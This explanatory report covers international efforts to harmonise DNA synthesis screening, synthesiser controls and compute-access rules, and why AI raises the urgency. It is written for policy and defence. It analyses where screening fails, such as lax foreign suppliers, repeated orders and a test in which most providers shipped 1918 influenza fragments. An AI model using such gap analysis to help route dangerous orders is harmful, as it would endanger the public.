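# International diplomacy on matching biosecurity and compute-access controls

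## What are these controls, and what would it mean for countries to match them?

Biosecurity controls are rules for keeping dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins away from people who might release them, on purpose or through carelessness. Older controls cover who may store or ship the organisms and how securely they must be kept. Newer ones cover nucleic acid synthesis, which means making DNA or RNA, chemically or with enzymes, from a digital sequence. Someone who can order the genes of a virus may not need a sample of it. Some governments have also begun to control compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI models, mostly for reasons that had little to do with biology. The two kinds of control are related because AI models can now help design biological sequences.

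All of these things cross borders. Roughly 200 companies make gene-length DNA, with about 33% of them in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide that staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The rules on who may buy from these companies are national. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues, 2026) points out that no binding global standard obliges every company to run the same checks, so the scrutiny an order gets can depend more on where the buyer places it than on how dangerous it is. Closing such differences is usually called harmonisation, which means making countries' rules the same, or close enough that complying with one country's rules largely satisfies the others.

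Checks on DNA orders began as a private initiative. In 2002 microbiologists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA. IFP estimates that this cost $300,000 then and that the materials would cost under $1,000 today. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private developers had written screening software for gene synthesis companies to use voluntarily by the mid-2000s, and American practice has since developed through reactive steps.

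### From computer file to tube

Suppose a researcher in Kenya wants the gene for green fluorescent protein, a harmless protein from jellyfish that biologists use to make cells glow. The gene is about 700 nucleotides (DNA letters) long.

She could start by downloading the sequence from a public database. If she wants a version that glows more brightly, she might ask a biological AI model, trained mainly on DNA or protein sequences, to propose changes. Large biological models run on specialised chips, which her university may rent by the hour from a cloud company with a data centre in another country. A government can check who buys or rents these chips.

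Next she sends the file to a provider, a company that makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to order. If the provider does sequence screening, its software first compares her sequence with known dangerous ones, checking both the DNA letters and the protein they code for. The purpose is to find any sequence of concern, meaning one that a rule or standard singles out for further checks, usually because it contributes to disease or toxicity.

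After a match, the provider investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use, then decides whether to make the sequence. Gammack describes this step from the perspective of the head of a DNA company in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. This customer screening is the expensive part because people still do much of it by hand. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18, compared with a typical price of $70 to $210 for a gene-length order.

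The jellyfish gene doesn't match any sequence of concern, so the provider makes it and ships it. A sequence of concern would bring further duties after the sale. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, recommends that both providers and customers verify each recipient of such material and keep records of every transfer.

The researcher doesn't need to order DNA from a provider and have it shipped if her department owns a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA or RNA in the user's own laboratory. The check then has to be built into the machine or made when the machine is sold. Either way, the DNA ends up in a laboratory, where a government can still decide which organisms the staff may keep and which experiments they may do. Even for one harmless gene, the chips, the provider, the maker of the machine and the laboratory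 could each fall under a different government.

### Four families of control

Screening rules require DNA providers to check orders so that a person can't get the genes of a dangerous pathogen by post. They have an advantage over other controls because a DNA order shows what the buyer wants as well as who the buyer is, whereas the sale of a pipette shows very little about intent. IFP's writers and their research partners assessed more than 200 other points at which a government might intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. That assessment comes from people whose employer funds work on DNA screening, though the argument about what an order shows doesn't depend on it.

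Equipment rules apply to those who make, sell or export DNA synthesis machines, and are meant to stop people from using their own machine to avoid a DNA provider's screening. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, describes a recent example, a US policy of 5 November 2026. Machines bought by federally funded laboratories must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Few benchtop machines are in use so far. IFP thinks it is far easier to build the checks in now than to retrofit thousands of machines later, and says that nobody in the world works on the problem full time.

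Laboratory-access rules govern who may hold dangerous pathogens and what they may do with them. A person who already has a live pathogen doesn't need to build one from ordered DNA, which is why IFP ranks live pathogens as a comparably important point to secure. The rules also guard against accidents, which screening DNA orders does little to prevent. Applying them takes more judgement than checking orders against a list of sequences. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health, as saying that one principle behind an American policy of July 2026 is that some research is too risky to pursue, including international research without appropriate oversight. An American official applying the policy therefore has to judge how well another country supervises its laboratories.

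Compute-access rules cover who may buy AI chips or use them remotely through a cloud service. Applied to biology, their purpose would be to keep the most capable design tools from people or states that might misuse them. Checking chip orders is much blunter than screening DNA orders, because the seller sees only a customer and a quantity, with no sequence to examine, and the same processor can model proteins or rank advertisements. Kato and colleagues stress that a sequence from a computer becomes biological material only when somebody synthesises it, so a check on compute also comes earlier than a check on DNA. Compute checks could therefore supplement DNA screening but hardly replace it.

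### Four meanings of "matching"

Successive US rules on the length at which screening starts show how far apart two careful governments could be. The 2024 framework, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security summarises it, asked providers to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides within an order. The November 2026 policy requires screening of every order of 50 nucleotides or more. The first figure is the length of a stretch to check and the second is a minimum order size, but they can still be compared, since an order of 120 nucleotides meets the second threshold and is too short to contain a stretch of 200.

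A high length threshold for screening DNA orders misses short pieces, which laboratories can join into long ones. A low threshold covers those pieces, but they carry less information, which makes it harder to tell a dangerous order from a harmless one. It also affects more companies, since IFP estimates that up to five times as many make short fragments as make gene-length DNA. Screening short pieces is becoming easier, and according to IFP, one existing tool can screen pieces of 30 nucleotides with few false alarms. Better software will not settle the harder question of how many small companies a government is willing to regulate.

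Take, then, an invented country A that screens from 50 nucleotides and an invented country B that screens from 200.

The two countries could adopt identical rules. B would move to 50, both would use the same list of sequences of concern, and a provider selling in both would need only one procedure. Identical rules are hard to maintain, though, because lists and software go out of date (the American policy calls for a review at least every four years). Both governments would have to adopt each revision at about the same time, or the rules would diverge again.

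A minimum floor is less demanding. It is a basic set of duties that every country accepts and may exceed. A and B agree that screening must start at no more than 200 nucleotides, and A keeps its threshold of 50. This helps most in countries that would otherwise have no rule. It still leaves room for regulatory arbitrage, the practice of moving an order to the country with the weakest rules, for orders between 50 and 200 nucleotides. Kato and colleagues nonetheless favor a floor. They reject identical regulation everywhere and propose a shared baseline of sequence screening, customer verification, record-keeping and the reporting of suspicious orders, with technical help for countries that would struggle to afford it.

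Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own screening threshold, but country A accepts a check or certificate from country B, so B's providers can sell in A without a second inspection. A therefore stops applying its own threshold to imports. An order of 120 nucleotides from B comes in unscreened, even though a domestic provider would have to screen the same order. That is tolerable between countries whose rules are already close, but hard to defend otherwise. Mutual recognition also suits customers. A researcher who orders from three providers today has to pass three separate legitimacy checks, and an IFP paper calls for a credential that she could earn once and use with all of them.

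The loosest arrangement is equivalent outcomes by different means. B stays at 200 but makes its providers keep records of shorter orders and pool them, so that worrying combinations can be detected. If tests show that the two systems catch about the same share of dangerous orders, each country accepts the other's system as good enough. Governments with different legal traditions may find this the easiest arrangement to sign. It is also the hardest to verify, because the tests have to be run in both countries and the results shown to both governments. Such results are sensitive. IFP reports that several tests of providers remain unpublished, partly to avoid exposing specific weaknesses. Without access to B's results, A would have to trust that the two systems are equivalent.

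Countries' practices can also converge without an agreement. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American market-access rules, which foreign suppliers must meet to sell to American buyers, may spread screening through commercial incentives rather than diplomacy. In the example, B's legal threshold would still be 200, but its exporters would screen from 50 because customers in A insist on it.

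### Who is involved

National governments write and enforce the binding rules. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does much of the technical work and is to test screening systems under the new policy. Industry consortia set voluntary rules for their members. The main one is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has members in the United States, Europe, the United Kingdom and China. Gammack, a supporter, calls its protocol useful but "largely an honor system". Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish technical specifications that any company or legislature can adopt. In informal export-control groups, states agree on a common list of goods that need an export licence, as the Australia Group does for biological and chemical goods. Treaty bodies give nearly all states a place to meet, but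 the main treaty in the field, the Biological Weapons Convention, bans the weapons without setting a procedure for screening orders. Non-profit organisations draft standards and build tools where governments have not. For example, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science is working with partners on a minimum standard for customer checks.

### Why AI has raised the urgency

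IFP says it knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. The argument for acting quickly rests largely on AI. An open letter, dated 3 June 2026 according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), asked the US Congress to make screening compulsory. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, who see a real possibility that the knowledge barriers around biological weapons will "meaningfully erode". These four companies build the AI systems that raise the concern, but the screening requirement would fall on a different industry. The letter addresses one legislature, but suppliers can ship the material worldwide, as Iraola Iribarren observes in *Tech giants warn AI safety gaps could hand bioweapons to bad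 actors*.

Test scores support the signatories. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions on troubleshooting lab work. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it and novices with AI help 28%, while the latest models on their own scored between 55% and 61%. AI has also advanced in designing genomes. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that in August 2026 *Science* published work from Stanford and the Arc Institute in which AI designed the genomes of 16 functional viruses, all of which infect bacteria. That matters for screening because most current software looks for resemblance to known threats.

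An AI model's ability to answer biology questions doesn't show that it helps people do laboratory work, and the best experiment on this found little evidence that it does. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model building a virus from its sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Four of the 77 people with the models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the success rate was 1.4 times as high with AI, but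 the range of 0.74 to 2.62 is compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a similar pattern among working scientists, citing a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found heavy use of AI but less help from it in lab experiments.

How long the trial's result will hold is in dispute. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' transcripts and found that the models of mid-2025 had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They infer that a new trial could find a larger effect, which is plausible but untested. Rule-making has moved more slowly than the models, even with one government revising its own rule. The executive order behind the new American screening policy dates from May 2025, before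 the trial began. The policy came out in November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, and will not be in full force until October 2027.

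## How much does one country's gap weaken everyone else's controls?

The new American screening policy covers federally funded laboratories. It does not cover sales from one foreign country to another, and much of the case for harmonisation rests on such sales. The argument is that buyers can order DNA from abroad, and a buyer refused by one provider will go to another, so the country with the weakest rules sets the level of protection for all the others.

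ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, warns that a single underregulated supplier can become a loophole that defeats screening for everyone. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, argue that malicious buyers don't need to fool a strict provider when a lax one elsewhere will take the order. Taken literally, the loophole argument would make every rule short of a worldwide one worthless, but Zakaria and colleagues don't go that far, since they also expect deterrence to grow disproportionately as more providers take part. How far to accept the argument depends on its premises, some of which are much better supported than others.

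### The premises

Buyers can order DNA from abroad. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) has mapped suppliers in 81 countries, according to a copy of its map page on the Longterm Wiki. But a gap in a country's law matters only if somebody there can fill the order. Gene-length DNA is hard to make accurately, as IFP points out, and most of the companies that make it are in China, the United States and the EU. A missing screening rule in China, which has the most gene-length providers, therefore adds a lot to the danger from mail orders, while one in a country with no DNA company adds little.

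Whether refused buyers try again is much less certain, because nobody is in a position to see it. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), the main European study of screening policy, draws on interviews with several DNA providers. The providers knew of no established channel outside their own industry consortium for reporting a worrying order. They had government contacts in Britain and the United States but none in the EU, and they did not know what the authorities did with a report. If a buyer took a refused order to another company, that company would probably have no way of knowing about the refusal.

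RAND's researchers assume two kinds of attacker. Naive attackers know nothing about screening and order from a company at random. Strategic attackers know how screening works and keep looking for a way around it, including suppliers outside the EU. Only strategic attackers would seek out a gap in one country's controls, so how much that gap weakens everyone else's controls depends on how many attackers there are of each kind.

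In RAND's model, a mandatory rule in the EU alone would stop 35% of attacks, with a range of 23% to 49%. Most of the other attackers succeed by ordering from foreign suppliers. Gaps abroad therefore remove much of the EU's protection but leave a useful part of it. If the weakest country set the level of protection for everyone, the figure would be close to zero. The 35% estimate depends on the researchers' assumptions about attackers, and there is very little experience to check those assumptions against.

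The weakest-link argument also has nothing to say about accidents, to which RAND attributes roughly half of the risk. Someone who orders a dangerous sequence by mistake is not hunting for a lax supplier, and a check by the usual provider will catch the mistake whatever other countries do. (About half of the accident risk comes from laboratories with approval to handle dangerous pathogens, where screening would make no difference.)

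### Would screening by 80% of providers be enough?

IFP claims that screening by roughly 80% of providers would meaningfully reduce risk as long as buyers cannot tell which providers screen. It thinks the weakest-link argument misunderstands how access controls work. Besides blocking orders, screening may deter buyers who fear being checked, and records of attempted orders may lead the police to those who try anyway.

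The effect of a gap depends heavily on what the buyer knows. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen orders, and that those who screen catch 90% of dangerous ones. A buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 20% chance of finding one that doesn't screen, and an 8% chance (a tenth of 80%) of finding one that screens but misses the order. The order therefore gets through 28% of the time, compared with 100% if the buyer already knows a supplier that doesn't screen.

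If coverage rises to 95%, the uninformed buyer's chance of success falls by about half, to 14.5%, but the informed buyer still always succeeds. Mistakes by suppliers who do screen now account for 9.5 of those 14.5 points, so better screening would achieve more than bringing in the last few suppliers.

Testing controls against a single order can make them look stronger than they are, because a refused buyer may try again. The table adds two cases. In one, the buyer tries up to three times and faces no consequences for a refusal. In the other, the buyer keeps trying, but half of all refusals end the attempt because the buyer is arrested or gives up.

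| Chance that the buyer obtains the DNA | 80% of suppliers screen | 95% of suppliers screen |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, one order | 28% | 14.5% |
| Uninformed, up to three orders, no consequences | 63% | 37% |
| Uninformed, keeps trying, half of refusals end the attempt | 44% | 25% |
| Knows an unscreened supplier | 100% | 100% |

Even an uninformed buyer would eventually succeed if refusals had no consequences and attempts were unlimited. Much of the value of partial coverage therefore depends on reporting refused orders. Based on RAND's interviews, such reporting barely exists in the EU.

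Buyers' knowledge of which suppliers don't screen matters even more. If a quarter of dangerous buyers know an unscreened supplier and each buyer places one order, 46% of the orders pass at 80% coverage and 36% at 95%. If that quarter didn't know, only 28% would pass at 80% coverage. On these numbers, IFP is right to emphasize ambiguity, which here stops more orders than another 15 points of coverage would.

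In 2025 IFP worked with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist, on its own, more elaborate model. It is a Markov chain, a sequence of steps with a probability attached to each. The buyer may give up before ordering, find a provider that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or fail and try again. Moving from 10% to 20% coverage made almost no difference, but the benefits rose quickly once coverage passed 50–60%. IFP's target is 80% by 2030, though it says nothing special happens at that exact level. Its essay describes the steps but doesn't give the probabilities, which a sceptic would want to examine, though IFP offers the model on request.

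The essay's main analogy, to LoJack, is less convincing. LoJack was a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars carried the device. That supports the general idea that ambiguity deters, but it is hard to reconcile with a model in which 10% or 20% coverage achieves almost nothing. A city can also tolerate the thefts that LoJack fails to prevent, whereas one successful order might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

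I find a different difficulty more serious for international policy, and it concerns where the unscreened suppliers are.

Because laws are public, a buyer can identify countries without a screening rule without any inside knowledge, and those countries stand out more as others adopt one. IFP answers that some providers in those countries screen voluntarily, so no buyer can be certain of avoiding a check. If half of the suppliers in a country with no rule screen anyway and catch 90% of dangerous orders, a dangerous order placed there passes 55% of the time, however many other governments require screening. That is well below certain success for the buyer, but about twice the 28% in the original example.

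The example assumes that each attempt is independent and that every supplier is equally able to make the sequence. It leaves out the effort of searching for a supplier and all the laboratory work that would follow a delivery. It also doesn't define "80% of suppliers", although the meaning isn't obvious.

### Do most providers already screen?

Two estimates of how much screening already happens seem to contradict each other. ChinaTalk writes that firms with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity screen voluntarily. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known providers, about one in ten, have publicly identifiable screening.

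The 80% figure comes from the companies themselves. In November 2009, five firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and announced that together they had about 80% of global gene synthesis capacity. Bionity's copy of the announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009), attributes the number to "the companies". Thirteen years later, *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American research group, still cited the IGSC for the figure and added that nobody knows the true shares of screened and unscreened DNA. RAND also calls the figure widely cited and unverified. The market has changed enormously since 2009, so the press release is poor evidence for the companies' share today.

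The 69 comes from the IBBIS map, which counts companies regardless of size. Its total of more than 700 includes resellers and makers of benchtop synthesisers, according to the copy on the Longterm Wiki. IFP's count of about 200 covers only makers of gene-length DNA. RAND cites a later total of about 1,000 companies, of which 69 are known to screen and 16 are known not to. There is little information on whether the rest screen, so the map does not show that nine in ten providers don't.

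Both figures could therefore be roughly right. RAND cites a market analysis in which five companies, all consortium members, take 45–50% of worldwide gene synthesis revenue. A few dozen large firms can make most of the DNA while hundreds of small ones, which may or may not check their orders, make the rest.

Whether the share of capacity or the number of companies matters more depends on the buyer. Share of capacity is the better guide for careless buyers, who probably go to a large, well-known company. The number of companies matters more when a determined buyer can try the small ones one by one. IFP's target is for more than 80% of *companies* to screen, so the industry's claim about 80% of capacity, even if true, would not show that the world has reached the target.

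### How good is the screening?

How much coverage helps depends on how well the covered companies' checks work. In a test by Edison, Toner and Esvelt, published in *Nature Communications* on 15 January 2026, 36 of 38 providers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza genome. According to Zakaria and colleagues, those 36 included 12 of the 13 consortium members tested, companies that any measure of coverage would count.

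The example above assumed that suppliers who screen catch nine in ten dangerous orders. If they catch only one in 13, as in that test, an uninformed buyer's single order passes 94% of the time at 80% coverage and 93% of the time at 95% coverage. Bringing more countries up to the standard of the companies in the test would have stopped almost no additional orders like these.

One test with one virus can't establish a catch rate for dangerous orders in general, and fragments are a long way from a working virus. IFP, which dates what appears to be the same study to 2025, says that people hotly debated its method. It adds that several unpublished studies support the broad finding that screening is inadequate, but IFP's writers worked on one of them, so this is not independent confirmation. Still, their goal is for 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, and the published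 result is very far from that. An agreement to screen therefore needs a way to test whether the screening works, because countries could match their rules perfectly and still share the same weakness.

### Why a provider may prefer not to screen

A DNA provider that screens orders pays for the software and staff, and sometimes loses a customer who doesn't want to wait, but everyone benefits from the lower risk of disease. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because a company that skips the checks gets the same safety without paying for it. IFP adds that misused DNA is hard to trace to its manufacturer without good records, so a careless company has little reason to fear blame.

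RAND estimates that a European mandate would raise the full cost of ordering DNA, including customers' own paperwork, by about 20% if providers passed on all their costs. Synthetic DNA is usually less than 1% of a research budget, so research would become at most 0.2% more expensive. A laboratory would hardly notice this, but a small DNA company might lose a lot of business to foreign rivals that charge less.

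ChinaTalk doubts that screening is much of a competitive burden, since the large firms with the most to lose have volunteered for it. But large firms have more reasons to volunteer. Some of RAND's interviewees mentioned liability and reputation, which matter less to a small, little-known supplier. IFP reports that responsible providers have repeatedly asked governments to require all providers to screen, which suggests that they do feel pressure from competitors that don't.

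When a country requires screening, its companies can no longer undercut each other by skipping it, but companies in a neighbouring country without the rule can still undercut them. That gives governments a reason to wait for each other, or to require checks from foreign suppliers who want to sell to their buyers. Many countries, though, have no rule simply because their governments have not yet considered one. Waiting makes sense only if acting alone would do a country more harm than good.

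### Does it pay to act alone?

Two cost-benefit studies conclude that the benefits of acting alone outweigh the costs. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the first, on the United Kingdom, in December 2025, according to a question to the British government recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). The study compares the cost of mandatory screening with the economic damage, deaths and illness that screening would prevent over 20 years. IFP reports that each £1 spent would avert £3.50 of losses, for a net gain of £150 million a year, which implies annual costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, expect broadly similar findings for the United States, based on the British result.

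RAND's researchers adapted the British model for the EU. They compared three policies with current practice over ten years: voluntary guidance, a condition attached to EU research funding, and a law covering the whole market. They ran the model 1,000 times, drawing a new value for each of its more than 200 uncertain inputs each time, to get a range of results.

Most of the benefit comes from preventing pandemics. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the yearly chance of a biological event as harmful as COVID-19 at 1.5%, given current AI capabilities. RAND's model starts from about 1% in 2027 and increases the risk as the DNA market grows. RAND valued the harm to the EU from one such event at €12 trillion to €28 trillion. It then estimated how often an event would start with a European DNA order and how often each policy would stop it.

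| RAND's estimates for the EU (yearly averages over ten years) | Voluntary guidance | Condition on EU funding | EU-wide mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | 1% | 6% | 35% |
| Cost | €38 million | €140 million | €660 million |
| Benefit | €180 million | €920 million | €4.1 billion |
| Net benefit | €140 million | €780 million | €3.5 billion |
| 90% range of net benefit | −€40 million to €720 million | −€70 million to €3.25 billion | −€0.4 billion to €14 billion |

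RAND's summary gives a higher average for the mandate, €4.6 billion a year, but in its detailed results that figure is for 2036 alone, and the ten-year average is €3.5 billion. On either figure, the mandate returns about €6 for every €1. This does not show that Europe would gain more than Britain, because the two studies use different periods and data.

The conclusion holds even if the inputs are quite far off. The mandate would lose money in 2036 if the yearly chance of a large pandemic were below 0.06%, which is less than a tenth of what the forecasters expect. It would also lose money if fewer than 20% of those covered complied, or if more than 11% of European research stopped or moved abroad, compared with RAND's estimate of 0.6%. About 7% of the simulations show a net loss, mostly those that drew a low pandemic risk. That risk is the most worrying input because it rests on expert opinion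 about a very rare event.

Some of the assumptions about attackers are also debatable. RAND's model gives a strategic attacker a limited number of safe attempts but does not calculate the chance of arrest, which is central to IFP's case. The mandate in the model binds researchers as well as providers, so a European scientist who bought from an unscreened foreign company would risk a penalty. That risk should keep legitimate laboratories from ordering abroad to save trouble, but it would do much less to discourage someone already planning a crime.

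RAND's European study and the British study shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other, because they share a model and an author, Richard Bruns. Sentinel Bio, whose staff wrote IFP's guide, commissioned the European study, as RAND discloses. Most of the quantitative case for screening comes from a small group of people who know each other's work, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

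RAND's study also allows a rough estimate of what gaps elsewhere cost the EU. In one scenario, a European mandate leads international suppliers to apply the same checks to customers outside the EU. The EU's average net benefit then rises from €3.5 billion to €5.4 billion a year, because fewer dangerous orders elsewhere turn into outbreaks that reach Europe. The extra €1.9 billion from better screening abroad is a little over half of what the EU could gain by itself. RAND presents this scenario as plausible, not as a forecast, and the gain would be smaller if companies moved to countries with weaker rules instead.

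## What do national rules on DNA synthesis require, and where do they differ?

Existing rules on DNA synthesis cover much less of the market than the EU-wide mandate in RAND's model, which is not yet law. The United States has made screening a condition of federal research funding. The European Commission has proposed a law requiring it for all sales in the EU, while Britain has published voluntary guidance. New Zealand's government included a screening requirement in a gene technology bill that stalled. China's Biosecurity Law provides for tracking certain equipment and biological agents but sets no procedure for screening DNA orders.

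| | Legal force | Who is bound | What it asks for | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (NSTM-6) | Condition of federal funding | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers who want them as customers | Screening from 50 nucleotides, customer checks, reports of flagged orders, eight years of records, machines that refuse unauthorised jobs | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility | Issued November 2026, full force October 2027 |
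| European Union (Biotech Act) | Proposed regulation | Companies selling in the EU, whoever the buyer is | Sequence and customer checks for DNA orders, controls on benchtop synthesisers | Fines, reportedly up to 5% of global revenue | Commission proposal of December 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance | Nobody | Sequence and customer checks by providers and machine makers | None | Published October 2024 |
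| New Zealand (Gene Technology Bill) | Bill | Nobody yet | A screening duty within a wider reform | None yet | Stalled |
| China (Biosecurity Law) | Statute | Buyers and importers of listed equipment and agents | Registration, traceability and a filing with the government | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan | In force since April 2021 |

The rules in the table differ most in what triggers a duty. In the United States, it depends on who funds the buyer. Under the European proposal, the sale itself would trigger it, and in China, the item must be on a government list. Two governments could therefore agree on every technical detail of screening and still have rules that cover very different sets of orders.

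### How the American rule took shape

US screening policy began in 2010, when the health department issued voluntary guidance for DNA providers. The department broadened the guidance in 2023, and according to ASPR, it now also recommends that makers of benchtop synthesisers verify their customers and identify sequences of concern before their machines make them.

On 29 April 2024, the White House made the advice a condition of federal life-science funding. Its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening required anyone spending this money on synthetic DNA or a synthesiser to buy from a company that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The first parts took effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, an executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework.

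*Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight*, an October 2025 article, describes a broader change in American policy, from controlling whole organisms to controlling sequences. That change requires a definition of a dangerous sequence, and the 2024 framework initially based its definition on similarity to listed pathogens and toxins. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a provider compared each stretch of 200 nucleotides, and the protein it would code for, with known sequences. The stretch was a sequence of concern if its best match belonged to a pathogen or toxin on a government list, unless an unregulated organism had an identical sequence. This exception was needed because dangerous and harmless microbes share many ordinary genes. Providers could also exempt sequences that posed no known risk, even if they came from listed organisms.

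The US rule itself used different lists for domestic and international orders. Providers checked domestic orders against the list of pathogens and toxins that US laboratories need permission to hold, and international orders against the Commerce Control List, which covers goods that may need an export licence. The customer's location could therefore affect whether a sequence triggered further checks.

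A harder screening test was due on 13 October 2026. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) explains that providers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a list. This test is more difficult to apply consistently than a shared list, because companies may disagree about what a sequence does. The government had promised guidance before the deadline but had published none by 2 October, when Ram was writing. The White House replaced the whole framework 23 days after the deadline.

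### What the policy of November 2026 requires

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) replaces the 2024 framework. The main change is that it adds outside verification. Providers largely attested to their own compliance under the old framework, but NIST will now write the screening standards and test the systems that compare orders with sequences of concern. The policy calls these systems, or the organisations that run them, "Screeners".

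CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the health department, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish a list of "Adherent Suppliers". To be listed, a supplier must send its orders of 50 nucleotides or more to a verified Screener, check who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep the records for at least eight years. Providers, machine makers and resellers may meet these conditions individually or jointly, so a small company need not build its own screening system. Once the purchasing rule takes effect, recipients of federal life-science funding, and anyone they pass it on to, must buy from listed suppliers.

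NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, NTI reports. That should reduce the disagreements a test of function can cause, since companies won't each have to work out their own definition, but it also makes the system depend heavily on one agency's judgement. As a safeguard, NIST is to test both Screeners and suppliers with deliberate attacks to see what they miss.

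The earlier framework asked suppliers to report suspicious orders. Under the new policy, Screeners will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve. The authorities could then notice patterns that no single supplier would see, which RAND's interviews suggest is almost impossible in the EU. They may also receive many reports about legitimate research, depending on what counts as a flag and on procedures that NIST has not yet written.

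The penalties fall mainly on the buyer. A violation can bring an immediate loss of federal funding and up to five years of ineligibility, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payment under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, so a university that claims federal money while wrongly certifying that it follows the rule could face a fraud case. The obvious sanction for a supplier is losing its place on the list, which matters a great deal only to a company that sells to universities.

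The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article relaying a report in *Science*. Counting from 5 November 2026, that period ends on 11 October 2027. Before then, NIST has to finish its standards and test the Screeners, and the health department has to approve enough suppliers for thousands of laboratories. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomes the move from voluntary checks to verified ones but doubts that the funding is assured. If NIST falls behind, the government will have to delay the purchasing rule or leave laboratories with few approved suppliers.

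Kevin Esvelt of MIT, a co-author of the influenza test described earlier, also supports the policy and expects it to make misuse harder. But he finds some of its key terms vague and notes that it doesn't cover shorter sequences or researchers without federal funding. He also expects it to create a lot of work for university biosafety officers, who would presumably have to make sure that every laboratory buys from the list.

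### Machines that check their own orders

A provider can refuse to ship a sequence, but the maker of a benchtop synthesiser is usually not involved in what the owner later does with it. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. NSTM-6 goes further and requires the machine itself to block any job until a verified Screener has authorised it. Because some laboratories work without an internet connection, the policy permits limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

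The duty applies to purchases, so it doesn't cover machines that laboratories already own. According to 王方's article, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told *Science* that many machines are already in use and remain open to misuse. Unrestricted machines sold before October 2027 will add to that number. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but doesn't require them to.

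The American rule also doesn't stop a manufacturer from selling an unrestricted model to private buyers. Some manufacturers may decide that making two versions isn't worth the cost and build the checks into every machine. That would extend the rule to customers it doesn't legally cover, including foreign ones, but the company could later reverse this commercial decision. Export licences for the machines are a separate control with its own lists.

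### What Congress could add for private buyers

NSTM-6 says agencies should implement the policy in a way that encourages screening of all orders. NTI calls this an aspiration, since nothing in the policy enforces it. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may well find it simpler to screen every order, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to start screening.

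RAND's European results give an idea of how many attacks that omission could let through. A funding condition stopped 6% of attacks, while a mandate for the whole market stopped 35%. The American percentages will differ, because federal money pays for a different share of research and NSTM-6 has stronger verification than a bare funding condition. In both places, though, a funding condition is weaker than a mandate because somebody planning an attack doesn't need a research grant.

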